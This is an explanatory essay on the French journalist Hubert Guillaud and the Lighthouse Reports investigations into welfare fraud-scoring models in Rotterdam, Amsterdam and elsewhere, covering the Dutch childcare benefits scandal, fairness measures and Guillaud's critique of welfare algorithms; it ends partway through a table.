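# Hubert Guillaud on the Lighthouse Reports "Suspicion Machines" investigations and French welfare algorithms

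## Who is Hubert Guillaud, and what had happened in the Netherlands?

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about how automated calculation affects the people subject to it, including benefit recipients, delivery riders and office workers. Much of his work brings foreign research and reporting to French readers. One of his subjects is the use of statistical models to choose which welfare recipients an agency will investigate. Journalists have examined this practice closely in the Netherlands, and the French family benefits offices (CAF), under their national fund (CNAF), also follow it. The Dutch cases are linked to a political disaster, the childcare benefits scandal, and its lessons for France depend on how much of it a model caused.

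### Guillaud's work

For many years Guillaud edited InternetActu, the online magazine of Fing (Fondation Internet Nouvelle Génération), a French think tank on the uses of digital technology. According to Mediamatic's speaker profile, *Hubert Guillaud*, the magazine had been an official partner of the newspaper site LeMonde.fr since 2009. He was already writing about welfare there. An article from ANAS, the French association of social workers, cites his February 2018 piece "L'austérité est un algorithme" (austerity is an algorithm). An essay by Gillian Terzis in the American magazine *Logic*, on Australia's automated welfare debts, has the same title.

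He had left the editorship by November 2022. The caption to Porlan's (2022) portrait, *Hubert Guillaud, journaliste spécialiste des systèmes techniques et numériques*, describes him as the former editor and mentions his new book on who profits from remote work, *Coincés dans Zoom*. He now writes the site Dans les algorithmes. In 2025 La Fabrique, in Paris, published his *Les algorithmes contre la société*, in which he argues that the systems now sorting welfare claimants, students and job applicants harm them because of the policies those systems serve, and that better engineering would not fix this.

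He had made much of the same argument three years earlier, in the Souveraine Tech interview *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022). There he said that computing systems "ont des objectifs, mais ne sont pas objectifs" (have objectives but are not objective), summarising the researcher Kate Crawford, who holds that bias is inherent in such systems. He himself added that justice and liberty are not parameters that can be entered in a spreadsheet, and that reducing everything to a number switches off empathy. His example was the CAF, which he said scored families for risk without telling them the score or how it was calculated, and without anyone auditing whether the checks were proportionate or fair.

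Guillaud said this in April 2022, about a year before the first detailed findings on Rotterdam appeared, so his opposition to welfare scoring does not rest on them. Part of his opposition concerns whether a state should rank its poor by suspicion at all, which an audit cannot settle, even though it can show that a model picks out migrants too often.

In the introduction to an interview with Guillaud, Berthier (2021) wrote of a "délire calculatoire" (a frenzy of calculation) and of a deep symbiosis between the neoliberal and digital projects. This wording is Berthier's, and Guillaud may not agree with it.

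### A relay with comments

A typical article on Dans les algorithmes is a long French summary of someone else's work, with translated quotations in italics and Guillaud's remarks in between. Guillaud covers books the same way. In *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l’oligarchie*, Guillaud (2026) presented an American book on labour organising through three extracts, about half an hour's reading. In *Le travail intellectuel est-il en train de devenir vain ?*, Guillaud (2026) discussed an essay on despair among technology workers, quoting the essayist at length and marking his opinions with "pour lui" (in his view). The site nonetheless files this article under "Édito", the heading for editorials.

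Guillaud does not always make clear whose words he is relaying. In *Employés… à se remplacer*, Guillaud (2026) describes a *New York Times* video about workers who train robots and introduces a nail technician who welcomes the extra income. He follows this with an unattributed quotation warning that companies will no longer need such workers once they have captured their skills. It may be the technician's second thought or the reporter's commentary, and a French reader would have to watch the video to find out.

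His 2022 remarks on the CAF also appear to relay someone else's findings. He credited a report by the association Changer de Cap, then said that in three quarters of the cases observed, a check led to the suspension of all a family's benefits. The association presumably observed these cases, since he mentioned no inquiry of his own. The figures in Guillaud's articles usually come from other people's work, and their strength depends on how that work was done, though this doesn't make his summaries unreliable.

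### How a risk score selects people

A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives each benefit recipient, and the agency uses it to choose whom to check. To build the model, analysts take the files of recipients whom investigators have already checked and fit a formula that links the findings to facts such as age, household, income or past contact with the office. The agency then uses the formula to score all current recipients and investigates those with the highest scores. A high score means that a recipient resembles people whose files turned out to be wrong before, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing. If earlier investigators looked harder at one group, they will have found more there, and the formula will give people in that group higher scores as a result.

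In an invented town with 10,000 recipients, 500 have had an overpayment (*indu* in French), meaning they received more than the rules allow, whether through error or fraud. One of them forgot to declare a small job and received €80 too much a month for three months, an overpayment of €240. Investigators have time for 1,000 checks. If they chose names at random, they would expect to find 50 overpayments. If they check the top 1,000 names on the scored list instead, they find 200.

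The model therefore finds four times as many problem files as drawing names from a hat would, but 800 of the 1,000 people it flags for a check are false positives, meaning that investigators find nothing wrong in their files. An agency defending the model can point out that these 800 are only about 8% of the 9,500 recipients whose files were in order, while a critic can point out that they are 80% of the people checked. Both percentages are correct, and a report that gives only one is incomplete.

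An overpayment also doesn't prove fraud, and most of the 200 may simply have filled in a form incorrectly. The distinction matters politically in France. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale repeats campaigners' complaint that the CNAF score, officially an anti-fraud tool, is really used to find overpayments, and that the vast majority of these are errors.

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as language skill can for ethnic origin. Suppose that 2,000 of the town's recipients were born abroad and that the analysts, to be fair, leave birthplace out of the model but keep a caseworker's mark for language skill. Of the 1,500 recipients with a low mark, 1,200 were born abroad. If the model selects one in three people with a low mark for investigation (500 checks) and spreads the other 500 checks evenly over everyone else, the checks are distributed as follows.

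| | Recipients | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 2,000 | 447 | 22% |
| Born in the country | 8,000 | 553 | 7% |

People born abroad are three times as likely to be checked, even though the model has no data on where anyone was born. Leaving out birthplace does not remove the disparity. Detecting it requires counting outcomes by group, which analysts cannot do without the data they left out.

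### SyRI and the judgment of 2020

The Dutch state's SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie) had gone further than scoring the clients of a single office. It linked data from several public bodies to flag possible welfare and tax fraud. A group of agencies, typically a municipality with the tax authority and the labour inspectorate, would ask the social affairs ministry to run a project on a district. The law allowed them to combine seventeen categories of data, including work, benefits, debts, housing and education. A separate bureau replaced names with codes, matched the files and applied the risk model. Analysts at the inspectorate then examined the hits, and the agencies received reports on people worth investigating, who were not notified.

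Civil rights organisations, two well-known writers and the trade union federation FNV took the state to court. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that a state may use new technology for it. But they found an intrusion on this scale disproportionate without safeguards that let somebody verify it. The state had not disclosed the model or its indicators, so neither the court nor a resident who wanted to contest a flag could check how the system worked.

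The judges saw a risk of unintended bias because the agencies had aimed SyRI at poor districts, but without access to the model they could not say whether any bias had occurred. They therefore did not find discrimination, though people often remember the judgment that way. The ruling set no limit on false positives and did not forbid risk scores. The government chose not to appeal.

### The childcare benefits scandal

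While that case was running, a worse affair was coming to light at the tax authority. Dutch parents pay a nursery or childminder and get part of the cost back as a benefit. The authority pays this benefit monthly in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income and hours, and settles the account after the year ends. Poorer families get the largest share of their costs back, so they also get the largest advances. An estimate made in January is often wrong by December.

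In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, collect benefits and leave. Parliament demanded a harder line. The authority set up an anti-fraud team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), which is unrelated to the French offices with the same initials.

In the same period it began to score benefit applications with a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials manually reviewed applications with high scores but received no explanation of why the scores were high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality without a model when searching for organised fraud.

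Many parents fell under suspicion in a cruder way, because they used a childminding agency that the anti-fraud team distrusted. The team stopped benefits for the agency's customers as a group. The National Ombudsman investigated one such operation in 2017, involving 232 families, and found that officials had cut off payments before establishing that any particular parent had done anything wrong. Parents sent in contracts and receipts, sometimes more than once, and could not find out what was missing.

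The authority then demanded repayment, reading the law as all or nothing. Suppose that a family's childcare cost €10,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €9,000 and the parents owed €1,000. If the parents could not prove that they had paid the last €100 of their share, they had to repay the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Officials could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. Families lost homes and jobs over debts of tens of thousands of euros.

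In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* (unprecedented injustice), a report that blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 had applied for recognition as victims by the end of 2023, and the authorities later accepted more than 40,000 of them. Each accepted parent is entitled to at least €30,000 and relief from many debts. Compensation for larger losses has been much slower because an official has to reconstruct what happened to a family over many years. Thousands of parents were still waiting in 2025.

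### What the model did, and what the law and the officials did

The affair is now often cited in arguments about algorithms. Blokker (2026), for example, begins *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* by observing that artificial intelligence is moving into government faster than legislation and human rights guarantees can adjust. That concern fits the risk model well but the repayment rule badly, because the rule was an interpretation of an ordinary statute, and human judges repeatedly endorsed it.

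The model selected which applications a suspicious official would review, and it selected applicants without Dutch nationality more often than their conduct could justify. That is a harm in itself, even to a family that kept its benefit after the review. But the size of the debt came from the all-or-nothing rule, which also ruined families whom an official had picked by hand or by lottery. Under a proportionate rule, the family with €100 unproven would have faced only an irritating letter and a small bill.

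The officials' share of the responsibility lies in between. They stopped payments before investigating, searched by nationality, and refused payment plans. Families who used a childminding agency that officials distrusted came under suspicion without needing a score from the model. The public tallies of victims don't separate parents selected by the model from those caught in such operations, so nobody can put a percentage on the algorithm's part in the scandal, but it was probably smaller than the phrase "algorithm scandal" suggests.

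A similar score in France therefore does not by itself predict a similar catastrophe. The comparison also has to cover how French offices recover overpayments, whether they suspend benefits during a check, and how soon a recipient can get a hearing.

The scandal also put Dutch cities under pressure to explain their own fraud models and gave reporters good reason to ask for the code. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands that investigates with media in several countries, obtained a model from Rotterdam and later followed Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer one.

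## What did the Suspicion Machines investigations find?

Lighthouse began publishing Suspicion Machines, its series on European welfare algorithms, in March 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the work took two years and more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The reporters wanted an agency's source code, which builds the model; the model file, which calculates the scores; and the training data, the past cases from which the software derives its formula. The code shows which facts go into a score. With the model file, a reporter can enter an invented person's details and see the resulting score.

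Authorities typically refused disclosure, arguing that it would help fraudsters or expose a supplier's technology. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code, so the series centred on it. The reporters did not consider Rotterdam's system especially novel.

### How the reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam first released the source code, a list of variables, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. This material allowed only a partial audit, which appeared in *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an early Lighthouse Reports article with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. In autumn 2022, facing a possible court case, the city agreed to hand over the model file too.

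Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of bar charts instead. In the code behind the charts, the reporters found the real records, which the city had left there by accident. The records covered 12,707 people the city had investigated and did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the file. The reporters consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, restricted access to the file, and decided to keep it until publication under European data protection law's exemption for journalism.

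The records did not include the outcome of each investigation, so the reporters could calculate anyone's risk score but could not check whether that person had broken a rule.

### How Rotterdam ranked 30,000 people

About 30,000 people receive welfare in Rotterdam. From 2017 the city gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. Officials sorted the list by score, treated the top tenth as high risk, and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

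The model is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. The software builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their numbers into the score. The answer to each question determines the next one, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. Nobody can tell the effect of, for example, being a mother by reading the code, so the reporters had to run the model.

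Rotterdam's fraud-scoring algorithm used 315 variables, from age and district to the length of a person's last relationship and the number of emails sent to the city. Of these, 54 were based on caseworkers' personal judgments. WIRED co-published the investigation, and its main article, also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), describes how the city converted written comments into data. Any comment became a 1 and an empty field a 0, so praise for a recipient's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about it. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score.

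### Which characteristics raised a score

Lighthouse Reports ran two tests for each characteristic. The first, statistical parity, compares how often real groups, such as men and women, fall in the high-risk tenth. The second, controlled statistical parity, changes one characteristic and keeps the rest the same. For gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both.

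The two tests gave different results for parents. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data as a whole. But when the reporters changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of 1.09. Most of parents' over-representation therefore seems to come from circumstances that go with having children, such as a past relationship.

The evidence for a language effect was stronger. About 20 variables concerned language, and when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam agreed that its language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born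 in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. This finding is less secure because when the reporters repeated their tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, men were slightly more likely to be in that group. Changing only gender still gave women higher scores in both sets of data.

Age had the largest effect on the scores the city used to rank recipients, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

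Small effects add up when one person has several of these characteristics. WIRED's example starts with a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815 on a list where higher numbers mean higher risk. Changing the man to a woman raises the rank by 4,542, and adding two children raises it by another 2,134. A recent break-up and trouble paying bills move this hypothetical mother past 27,000, where the highest-risk tenth begins. These ranks are estimates, because the reporters never had the city's list and simulated one from the average and spread of its scores. In a separate test, the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

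Rotterdam acknowledged the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had also told the reporters that it never used the bias test written into its code, though Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said staff had run comparable ones. In 2021, the city councillor Richard Moti had insisted that there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs.

### How accurate it was, and why the city stopped

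By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of recipients. If "accurate" means the share of checks that find a breach, checks would have found one in about 32 of every 100 people the model selected, and the other 68 would have been false positives.

The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, whom the reporters asked to review the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". She was looking at a curve that plots the share of real cases caught against the share of blameless people flagged, and it ran close to the line that random selection would produce. Her verdict seems too harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, since an office that can make 1,000 checks would welcome 50 percent more hits. For the people selected, the model was still a poor tool. Its "fraud"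 label also covered honest mistakes, and Rotterdam itself attributed many breaches to reporting rules that recipients did not understand.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. A companion WIRED article carried by Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to external auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had found bias in its own tests and could not remove it, even after changing its selection of variables four times. The two explanations are compatible, and both date the suspension well before the series appeared. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is therefore wrong to say that the 2023 investigation forced Rotterdam to suspend its system.

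### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In January 2023 the reporters sent Amsterdam a similar request, and the city complied at once. It had been working since 2019 on a model called Smart Check, which it believed avoided the faults of earlier systems. Smart Check scored new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving it. Amsterdam's caseworkers read each application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city wanted a model to take over this first reading and send investigators fewer applications, with real problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

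The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised a score. They used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

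Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded by using fewer variables and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

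### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

The city also had to define fairness. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that no group would face more needless investigations than another. An invented example shows what this choice leaves out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a real problem | 400 | 200 |
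| Rightly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |

This model is fair by Amsterdam's measure because it wrongly flags 10 percent of each group. But its flags are less reliable for group B, where half are wrong, compared with a third in group A. Group A fares worse among people whose applications were in order, because the model flags 100 out of 600 of them (17 percent), compared with 100 out of 800 in group B (12.5 percent).

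No adjustment can satisfy all three measures while the groups differ in how often they make mistakes, unless the model wrongly flags no one. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That claim does not follow, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

Smart Check's first version had this problem with real applicants. It flagged 53 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 35 percent of Dutch applicants. Among people who needed no investigation, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But among the people it flagged, 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch needed no investigation. An official could have used the last two figures to argue that the model was harder on the Dutch.

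### The correction and the live pilot

The city tested this first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By its chosen measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

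To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Past applications with a real problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications without a problem, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and problems in the training data. In a new test, the difference in wrongful flags almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. After publication, Amsterdam confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

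From June to August 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and the share of flagged applications with a real problem was hardly higher than when caseworkers did the flagging.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases in its training data had a problem, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. Lighthouse has no such explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may be chance, because a three-month pilot can wrongly flag only a few people in each group.

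Staff asked for another year or so of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a trial in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Caseworkers have gone back to screening applications on their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a choice, because the city's analysis had found bias in the caseworkers' work. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

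### Spain, Denmark, Serbia and Sweden

The findings from other countries are based on less access. In Spain, the social security institute has used two models since 2018 to estimate which people on sick leave could return to work. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Spain's AI Doctor*, senior officials admitted to reporters that the models were "not accurate", but the institute would not answer questions about bias. Denmark's benefits agency uses nationality as a variable and searches records for a "presumed partner". Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023) reports that only 8 percent of the nearly 50,000 cases the agency selected in 2022 led to a penalty. The head of the agency's data unit replied that a person always reviews the file and that random checks also burden innocent people. Sesar's *The Social Card Registry in Serbia* describes the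 country's Social Card as a central database that combines official records on claimants. Amnesty International found in 2023 that people had lost their benefits after its introduction, particularly Roma and people with disabilities. In Sweden, a model for parents' sick-child benefit selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although random checks showed that women made no more mistakes. In Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the official in charge answered that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision.

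### What the reporters could not test

The Swedish finding is stronger in one respect than anything from Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports had the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017, including 1,047 that the agency had chosen at random. The random cases show how often each group actually makes mistakes, so the reporters could tell that the extra suspicion of women had no basis. But the agency withheld the model, so the reporters could not find out what caused the extra suspicion.

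In Rotterdam, the reporters had the model but not the results of the city's checks. They could show that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but could not rule out that people with poor Dutch had more overpayments. Even the missing results might not have settled this. The city had picked many of the 12,707 people through anonymous tips or by checking a whole category, such as all men in one postcode area, and checking a group more closely turns up more breaches in that group. Only the randomly chosen cases would give a fair comparison, and Rotterdam did not say which those were.

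Amsterdam supplied the model and results, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual files. City staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back totals, which the reporters had to trust. When the staff repeated parts of their earlier work, they got slightly different numbers. The reporters saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

This kind of algorithm audit, a systematic test of what a system does against a stated standard, also leaves out what happens after someone is selected for a check. The reporters had to learn from interviews how long families waited for their money during a check and whether investigators treated them decently.

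### Developments since the investigations

Sweden's welfare agency has since stopped using its model. The country's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025 after the reporting, and closed it that November because the model was no longer in use. The welfare agency did not concede discrimination, and told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI regulation.

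The Dutch debate has moved from individual models to data-driven profiling itself. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body created partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, recommended halting such profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards exist. It accepted that a halt would seriously affect government agencies, as NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports.

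A month later, Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) called for a complete ban on these systems in policing, social security and migration. In the Dutch summary, Amnesty argues that technical corrections can never fully remove bias from data about people, and that no model can validly predict whether an individual will commit benefit fraud. Amsterdam's experience supports the first claim, at least as a warning. The second is harder to reconcile with Rotterdam's evaluation, in which the model was better than random selection at finding breaches, although these were breaches of any kind, including honest mistakes. Amnesty considers the comparison with random selection superficial, and wants governments to prove that checks based on predictions bring a real benefit to society.

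## How did Guillaud report and interpret the foreign cases?

Guillaud relays a great deal of foreign reporting, but no text has been found in which he names Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam's model or Amsterdam's Smart Check. One may exist among his articles from 2023 to 2025. For now, his view of the Rotterdam and Amsterdam systems can only be inferred from his comments on other cases. French readers did not need him to learn about the Amsterdam story, because SKOS, the Swiss association of social assistance bodies, carries a French translation.

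### The texts by date

- February 2018: "L'austérité est un algorithme", in InternetActu, covers Australia's automated welfare debts and a similar affair in Michigan.
- 2021: in an interview with Berthier, *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?* (2021), Guillaud brings up the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in a single sentence.
- April 2022: the Souveraine Tech interview takes its welfare example from France.
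- 2025: the book *Les algorithmes contre la société* makes his general case against systems that sort people.
- 6 October 2026: in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026), Guillaud summarises a handbook for data scientists by the researcher Ben Green.
- 15 October 2026: in *IA : un conflit de classe* (2026), Guillaud argues that attitudes to AI follow social class.
- 3 December 2026: in *Auditer l'IA* (2026), Guillaud reviews *Auditing AI*, a short book from MIT Press.

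The 2018, 2021 and 2022 texts predate the Rotterdam findings, which Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published in March 2023 as a four-part series called "I am not a number".

### Australia and Michigan

Magos (2020), in *Résister à l'algocratie*, a booklet for Belgian professionals who work with families, cites Guillaud's 2018 article when recounting the two affairs.

In Australia the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income that recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, recipients had to explain the gap through an online portal, in some cases for fortnights as far back as 2010. If they no longer had the records, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Artificial Administration in Action*, an algorithm divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

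Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and draws benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no earnings. Averaged over the full year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have thirteen fortnights of undeclared income and to owe a debt.

The Australian scheme calculated debts and had little in common with a risk score. It was not trained on past investigations and did not take anyone's language or origin into account. It made errors in the calculations for people with irregular work, who then had to prove the mistakes. Automation was not new to Australian welfare, and computers had for years protected claimants from some of the mistakes of overstretched staff. The government had counted on large savings from the scheme, so the title "austerity is an algorithm", which Guillaud seems to have taken from Terzis's essay, fits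 this case better than any of the Dutch ones.

The version that reached Magos's readers contains two errors. Magos writes that a Senate inquiry in May 2017 forced the government to suspend the system, but *Centrelink's Big Data 'Robo-Debt' Fiasco of 2016-20* (Clarke, 2018, later updated) dates the end of the affair to 2020. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion in all. Magos also writes that Michigan's unemployment agency demanded repayment from 93 percent of its claimants. That figure is actually the share of fraud findings that proved wrong when the state reviewed some 22,000 that its software had made without human involvement. Either writer could have introduced these errors, so it would be unfair to attribute them to Guillaud without seeing the original article.

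### One sentence on the Netherlands

In the interview with Berthier, Guillaud argued that some things should stay out of computers altogether. He cited the sociologist Vincent Dubois, whose book *Contrôler les assistés* describes French public services exchanging ever more information about benefit recipients. Guillaud feared that one office's decision would spread through linked services in "cascades d'exclusions discriminatoires" (cascades of discriminatory exclusions). As an example, he said that some 26,000 families in the Netherlands had been wrongly accused of benefit fraud. He linked to a 15 January 2021 article in the regional newspaper *La Voix du Nord*, published the day the Dutch government resigned.

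The number matches the official estimate at the time. The sentence leaves out nationality, although the Dutch data protection authority had ruled on it in July 2020 and Amnesty International later centred its report on it. It also leaves out the repayment rule that produced the enormous debts and the judges who upheld that rule. Guillaud called the affair a scandal linked to the automation of benefits. A French reader with no other source would probably conclude that software had accused the families, when in many cases officials had.

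Guillaud added the cascade himself, and it only partly fits. One accusation did lead to further problems for a family, but mainly through unpaid bills, not the linked databases he had in mind. SyRI would have been a better example of those, though its flags led to investigations and didn't automatically exclude anyone. By the following year he had shifted his emphasis, telling Souveraine Tech that the linking of files worried him less than the number of officials who could open them.

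### Biased data, the hunt for fraud, or austerity?

Guillaud said in 2021 that AI was rooted in data from the past and could turn out racist and discriminatory, but he gave bias a minor role. He told Berthier that automation erodes people's rights because governments introduce it above all to reduce the number of beneficiaries, under "une politique économique d'austérité" (an economic policy of austerity).

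He supported this by arguing that the state builds systems to track fraud among the poorest but none to track tax evasion, although he put benefit fraud at between €1 billion and €10 billion and tax fraud at €100 billion or more. He named no source for either figure. He also overstated the contrast, because the French tax administration has used data mining to choose whom to audit since 2014. His other comparison is more convincing. The charity Secours catholique estimated that, on average, about 30 percent of people entitled to benefits do not claim them, and Guillaud asked why nobody builds systems to find these people. He would judge a welfare office by its generosity and by how many people it reaches, not by the overpayments it recovers.

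Guillaud faults governments for aiming to hunt fraud among the poor, and he attributes that aim to austerity. The Australian case supports both claims. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports the first, but the Dutch parliament demanded a harder line after reports of organised fraud by gangs. That is a different motive from saving money, even if the two often go together.

Amsterdam is harder for him to explain. The city hoped to save money, but it also consulted benefit recipients, and a GreenLeft politician stopped the model because it was biased. A government interested only in cutting the welfare rolls would have had little reason to stop it. Guillaud could answer that the city went ahead with the pilot even though the recipients' council opposed it.

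Guillaud applies the same kind of explanation outside welfare. In the October 2026 editorial on class, he concedes that his reading of the world is "parfois un peu binaire" (sometimes a little binary), then sets AI's supporters at the top of society against its opponents at the bottom. His evidence includes a Gallup survey that, taken at face value, counts against a class explanation, because it found that American opposition to data centres does not vary significantly with income or education.

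### Whether a better model would help

Guillaud had doubts about better models before Amsterdam's experiment. In 2021, he used the ranking of French school leavers as an example. Designers proposed comparing each pupil's marks with the class average, so that a strong pupil in a demanding class would not lose out, and then adding further corrections. He warned that trying to achieve justice through calculation might not produce any, and that political argument would be reduced to a dispute about formulas.

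He was no more hopeful about transparency. He told Berthier that opening the code and data would not turn right-wing technologies into left-wing ones, because the problem was what the calculations produced. Lighthouse's method depends on obtaining code, and Rotterdam's code revealed much that the city's assurances had not, so disclosure can do more than Guillaud allowed. But disclosure could not settle whether the city should rank its welfare recipients at all.

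Guillaud took a more practical version of the argument from Ben Green's handbook. Green criticises "algorithmic formalism", the practice of judging an algorithm by its mathematical properties while ignoring how people use it. His alternative, "algorithmic realism", starts from the social problem. In Guillaud's account, Green once worked with Boston's emergency services to shorten response times. The obvious project was a formula for positioning ambulances. Green found in the data that many call-outs were really requests for social services, concentrated in certain districts and in the late afternoon and early evening. The city created a dedicated team for these requests, which freed ambulances for medical emergencies.

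Guillaud's article then turns to fairness, under a heading about moving from fairness measures to structural interventions. Green had argued in earlier academic work that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable only if one treats the decision in isolation. A reformer can also make less depend on the decision. Two suggestions for the Dutch cities follow from this argument, though neither Green nor Guillaud makes them. Amsterdam might keep paying applicants while investigators look at their files, so that a wrongful flag does them less harm. Rotterdam, which blamed many breaches on rules that recipients did not understand, might benefit from simpler rules.

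The Boston story also counts against Guillaud's passing remark that calculations are "plus souvent défaillants qu'autre chose" (more often faulty than anything else), because data analysis showed what the ambulances were doing. The remark is much more pessimistic than the book he is recommending. Green wants data scientists to ask better questions, and his book is a manual for them.

### Slow, toothless and still the least bad

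*Auditing AI* has eleven authors, including computer scientists, a historian and a journalist. They define an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards concerning an AI system. They open with the formula for allocating donated kidneys, which doctors and patients have repeatedly checked for disparities and revised. Guillaud reports that they think such cases show that audits can secure fairness and play a major democratic role.

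Guillaud then says openly that he would draw a different lesson from the same cases, so here a reader can easily tell his opinion from the authors'. In his view, audits are difficult and slow, and companies found at fault suffer very little, but audits remain "la moins pire" (the least bad) solution for lack of a better one. He also warns in his introduction that auditing could become the only way of regulating AI and lose its force through overuse.

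The facts he relays are less reliable. Three of his examples differ from the public record in ways that affect the argument, although some of these differences may come from the book.

| Example | Guillaud's version | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Sabre, American Airlines' booking system, which favoured the airline's own flights | Regulators banned the system and demanded a common one | Rules of 1984 banned biased displays and required disclosure of the ranking criteria; Sabre carried on |
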